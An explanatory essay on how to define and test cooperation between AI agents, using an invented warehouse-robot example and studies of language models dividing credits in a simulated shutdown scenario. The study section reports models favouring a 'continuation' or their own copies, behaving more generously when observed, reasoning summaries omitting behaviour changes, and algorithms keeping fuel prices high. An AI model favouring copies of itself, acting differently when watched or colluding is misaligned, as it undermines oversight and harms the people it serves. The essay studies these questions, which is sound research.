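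Hammond and colleagues define failures of cooperation by the agents' objectives and the outcome. In miscoordination, agents with the same objective fail to achieve it. In conflict, agents with partly different objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as companies secretly keeping prices high at their customers' expense. None of these definitions requires training to have favoured the behaviour for its benefit to another agent.

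Researchers who build tests often use narrower definitions that are also based on effects. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) records a "cooperative event" whenever an agent blocks a laser of its own colour while an agent of another colour stands further along the beam. The blocking agent would count as cooperating even if it was only walking through the beam on its way somewhere else. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) measures whether an agent achieves mutual gains across many partners and settings. This makes a lucky accident less likely to count, but an agent could still do well if helping others were always a side effect of helping itself.

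The field has no settled definition of a cooperative agent. *Cooperative Agents*, part of an online course by the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls the search for a formal definition "an ongoing area of research". The Foundation also distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. The selection definition is closer to describing an agent's tendency to help than its ability to help, but an agent can have that tendency regardless of why training produced it.

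### Clearing a path

Researchers could apply the selection definition to a trained agent, as in this invented example. Two robots, A and B, use a warehouse corridor with five boxes in the way. A's training rewards it only for its own deliveries. Moving a box takes time, which reduces A's reward by 2 points. Moving the first box raises A's reward from later trips by 5 points, the second by 4, the third by 3, the fourth by 1 and the fifth by nothing. A therefore learns to move three boxes. Each box A moves also gives B 3 points, so B gains 9.

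Under the effect definition, A is cooperating. To apply the selection definition, researchers could give B its own corridor, so that B no longer gained from A's work, and retrain A from scratch. A would still learn to move three boxes, so B's 9 points were a by-product.

They could also train A again with half of B's gain added to its reward, so that each box would bring A another 1.5 points. The fourth box would then be worth 2.5 points, more than the 2 points A loses by moving it, but the fifth would be worth only 1.5. A would learn to move four boxes, and training would have favoured moving the fourth because it benefits B.

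This second comparison makes the first more convincing, though it doesn't show that A was cooperating before the reward changed. If A still moved only three boxes when B's gain was part of its reward, the training might be too short or too insensitive for B's gain to affect what A learns. Removing B's gain would then leave A's behavior unchanged whether or not that gain mattered. Training can also turn out differently by chance, so researchers would need to repeat each version several times, as Waibel and colleagues did with their populations.

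B's gain can also affect A's reward when the reward function doesn't include B. Suppose B brings A the parcels that A delivers. If B gets through the corridor faster, A has more to deliver, which is worth 1.5 points to A for each box it moves. A again learns to move four boxes, although its reward still counts only its own deliveries.

| How B's gain affects A's reward | Boxes moved when B uses the corridor | Boxes moved after retraining with B elsewhere |
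|---|---|---|
| It has no effect | 3 | 3 |
| The designer adds half of it to A's reward | 4 | 3 |
| B works faster and brings A more parcels | 4 | 3 |

Adding half of B's gain to A's reward works much like relatedness. When A's return comes from B bringing more parcels, A's help is closer to a cherry tree's nectar, because the return depends on what B does next. Both count as cooperation under the selection definition. But a developer who read only the reward function could not tell whether a robot gets a return from B. To explain why training favoured a behaviour, researchers therefore need to know how other agents respond to it, as well as the objective.

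Agents can learn to cooperate through such responses. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) trained self-interested agents with many different partners. The agents learned to adjust to each partner during an interaction, without further training. This made them vulnerable to extortion, in which one player pressures the other into accepting a worse deal. Because each agent could put this pressure on the other, both learned to cooperate. Each agent gains by influencing what the other does, so this cooperation is more like reciprocity than like clearing a corridor for one's own use.

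### What an agent is aiming at

Retraining can show what training rewarded, but not what the trained agent aims at. Biologists make a similar distinction between ultimate and proximate explanations. The robots that shared food had networks too simple to remember earlier encounters. Selection favoured sharing because it helped the robots' relatives, but nothing suggests that the robots aimed to help them.

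Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward changes an agent during training but need not become what the agent pursues. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris compare several views about what powerful AI systems will pursue, including reward itself, a mixture of habits that depend on context, and an almost arbitrary long-term goal. They point out that the same argument supports each view, because a system with any of these motivations would do well in training, so training could produce it.

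The warehouse robot that moves four boxes could likewise be aiming to score points, to keep the corridor clear or to help B. It would behave the same way under each aim until circumstances changed. Suppose B gets a new job storing boxes in the corridor. A robot that aims to keep the corridor clear will undo B's work, while one that aims to help B should leave the boxes alone. According to a follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, the main reason for distinguishing motives is that identical behaviour in training can lead to very different results once a system is in use. The post also acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them.

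Researchers can look for an agent's aims by changing what it knows or what it stands to gain. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, the researchers made a robot's partner invisible, so that the robot could help only by chance. Unrelated robots helped even less when they could see their partners, which means they were avoiding helping. If the warehouse robot moved four boxes whether or not it could detect B, it would probably not be aiming to help B, even if training had rewarded it for helping.

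### Testing language models

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) used this approach to study why language models help each other. They told each model that it was one of many instances on a platform where it had to earn credits by doing tasks. Each instance lost 10 credits every round and would be shut down if its balance fell below zero. The model then chose how to divide credits or tasks between itself and another instance. Perrault and Wilder varied what they said about the other instance and whether future partners would see the choice.

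OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give 10,000 credits to an instance described as its "continuation". It almost never did so for a "fork", although the descriptions were otherwise identical and helping either would bring the same return. Perrault and Wilder take this as evidence that the model values instances for their own sake when they seem close to itself. The model may also have treated its continuation as itself, in which case it was not clearly helping another individual.

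When future partners would see its choices, GPT-5.6 Sol gave other instances more credits and more of the tasks they preferred. Some of its help therefore depended on getting something back. Another model, GLM 5.3, behaved similarly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 valued almost every other instance's credits as much as its own, and making its choices public had little effect. It was less generous to an instance that supposedly spent its spare credits on video games, and more willing to let that instance be shut down.

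When Perrault and Wilder told Claude Fable 5.1 that the simulation would run many times and that success meant a high average score for the model, it began to give more weight to credits for its own copies than to credits for others. The other two models mostly took more for themselves.

The models' explanations were not a reliable substitute for these tests, since several changes in GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour hardly appeared in the summaries of its reasoning. The results may not apply outside the simulation, and GLM 5.3 mentioned in 19% of its ordinary responses that the situation might be a test or otherwise artificial. The experiment also used finished models without retraining them, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5.1 helps without expecting a return because its training rewarded helping, because it learned from human writing, or for some other reason.

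### Which definition helps an evaluator

The effect definition lets people who evaluate AI systems measure cooperation from what agents do. This is useful because they often have no access to the training records, and retraining a large language model to remove one benefit would be very expensive. The definition also suits questions about whether a group is working well now or harming someone else. Hammond and colleagues report that after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, profit margins rose by 28% in some markets with only two competitors. Drivers paid more regardless of why each algorithm kept its prices high.

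The reason a station's algorithm keeps prices high matters more to someone trying to bring them down. If it does so because its rival responds by doing the same, making it harder for the algorithms to react to each other might help. That would probably make little difference if high prices would be profitable whatever the rival did.

Closer observation can partly make up for missing training records. *Coordination Matters* (2026) recommends looking at how agents interact as well as what they achieve, because groups can reach similar results in different ways. An evaluator watching the warehouse robots might notice that A always moves the box that blocks B most, even when another box blocks A more. This would be some evidence that A responds to B's needs, although A might still be doing it for the parcels B brings.

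Perrault and Wilder argue that knowing why agents cooperate helps predict what they will do when their interests diverge. An agent that cares about its group for the group's sake should keep helping a copy whose reward is opposed to its own, while one that helps only because copies share its goals should stop. These predictions depend on the agent's aims, and what training rewarded is only indirect evidence of those aims. An evaluator who can test the agent in such a conflict will usually learn more from the test than from the training objective.

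The training objective is more useful to a developer who wants to change the behaviour. If A moves the fourth box because B brings it more parcels, A's reward function doesn't include B's gain, so the developer can't change the behaviour by removing that term. The developer would have to change how B's work affects A's deliveries and retrain A.
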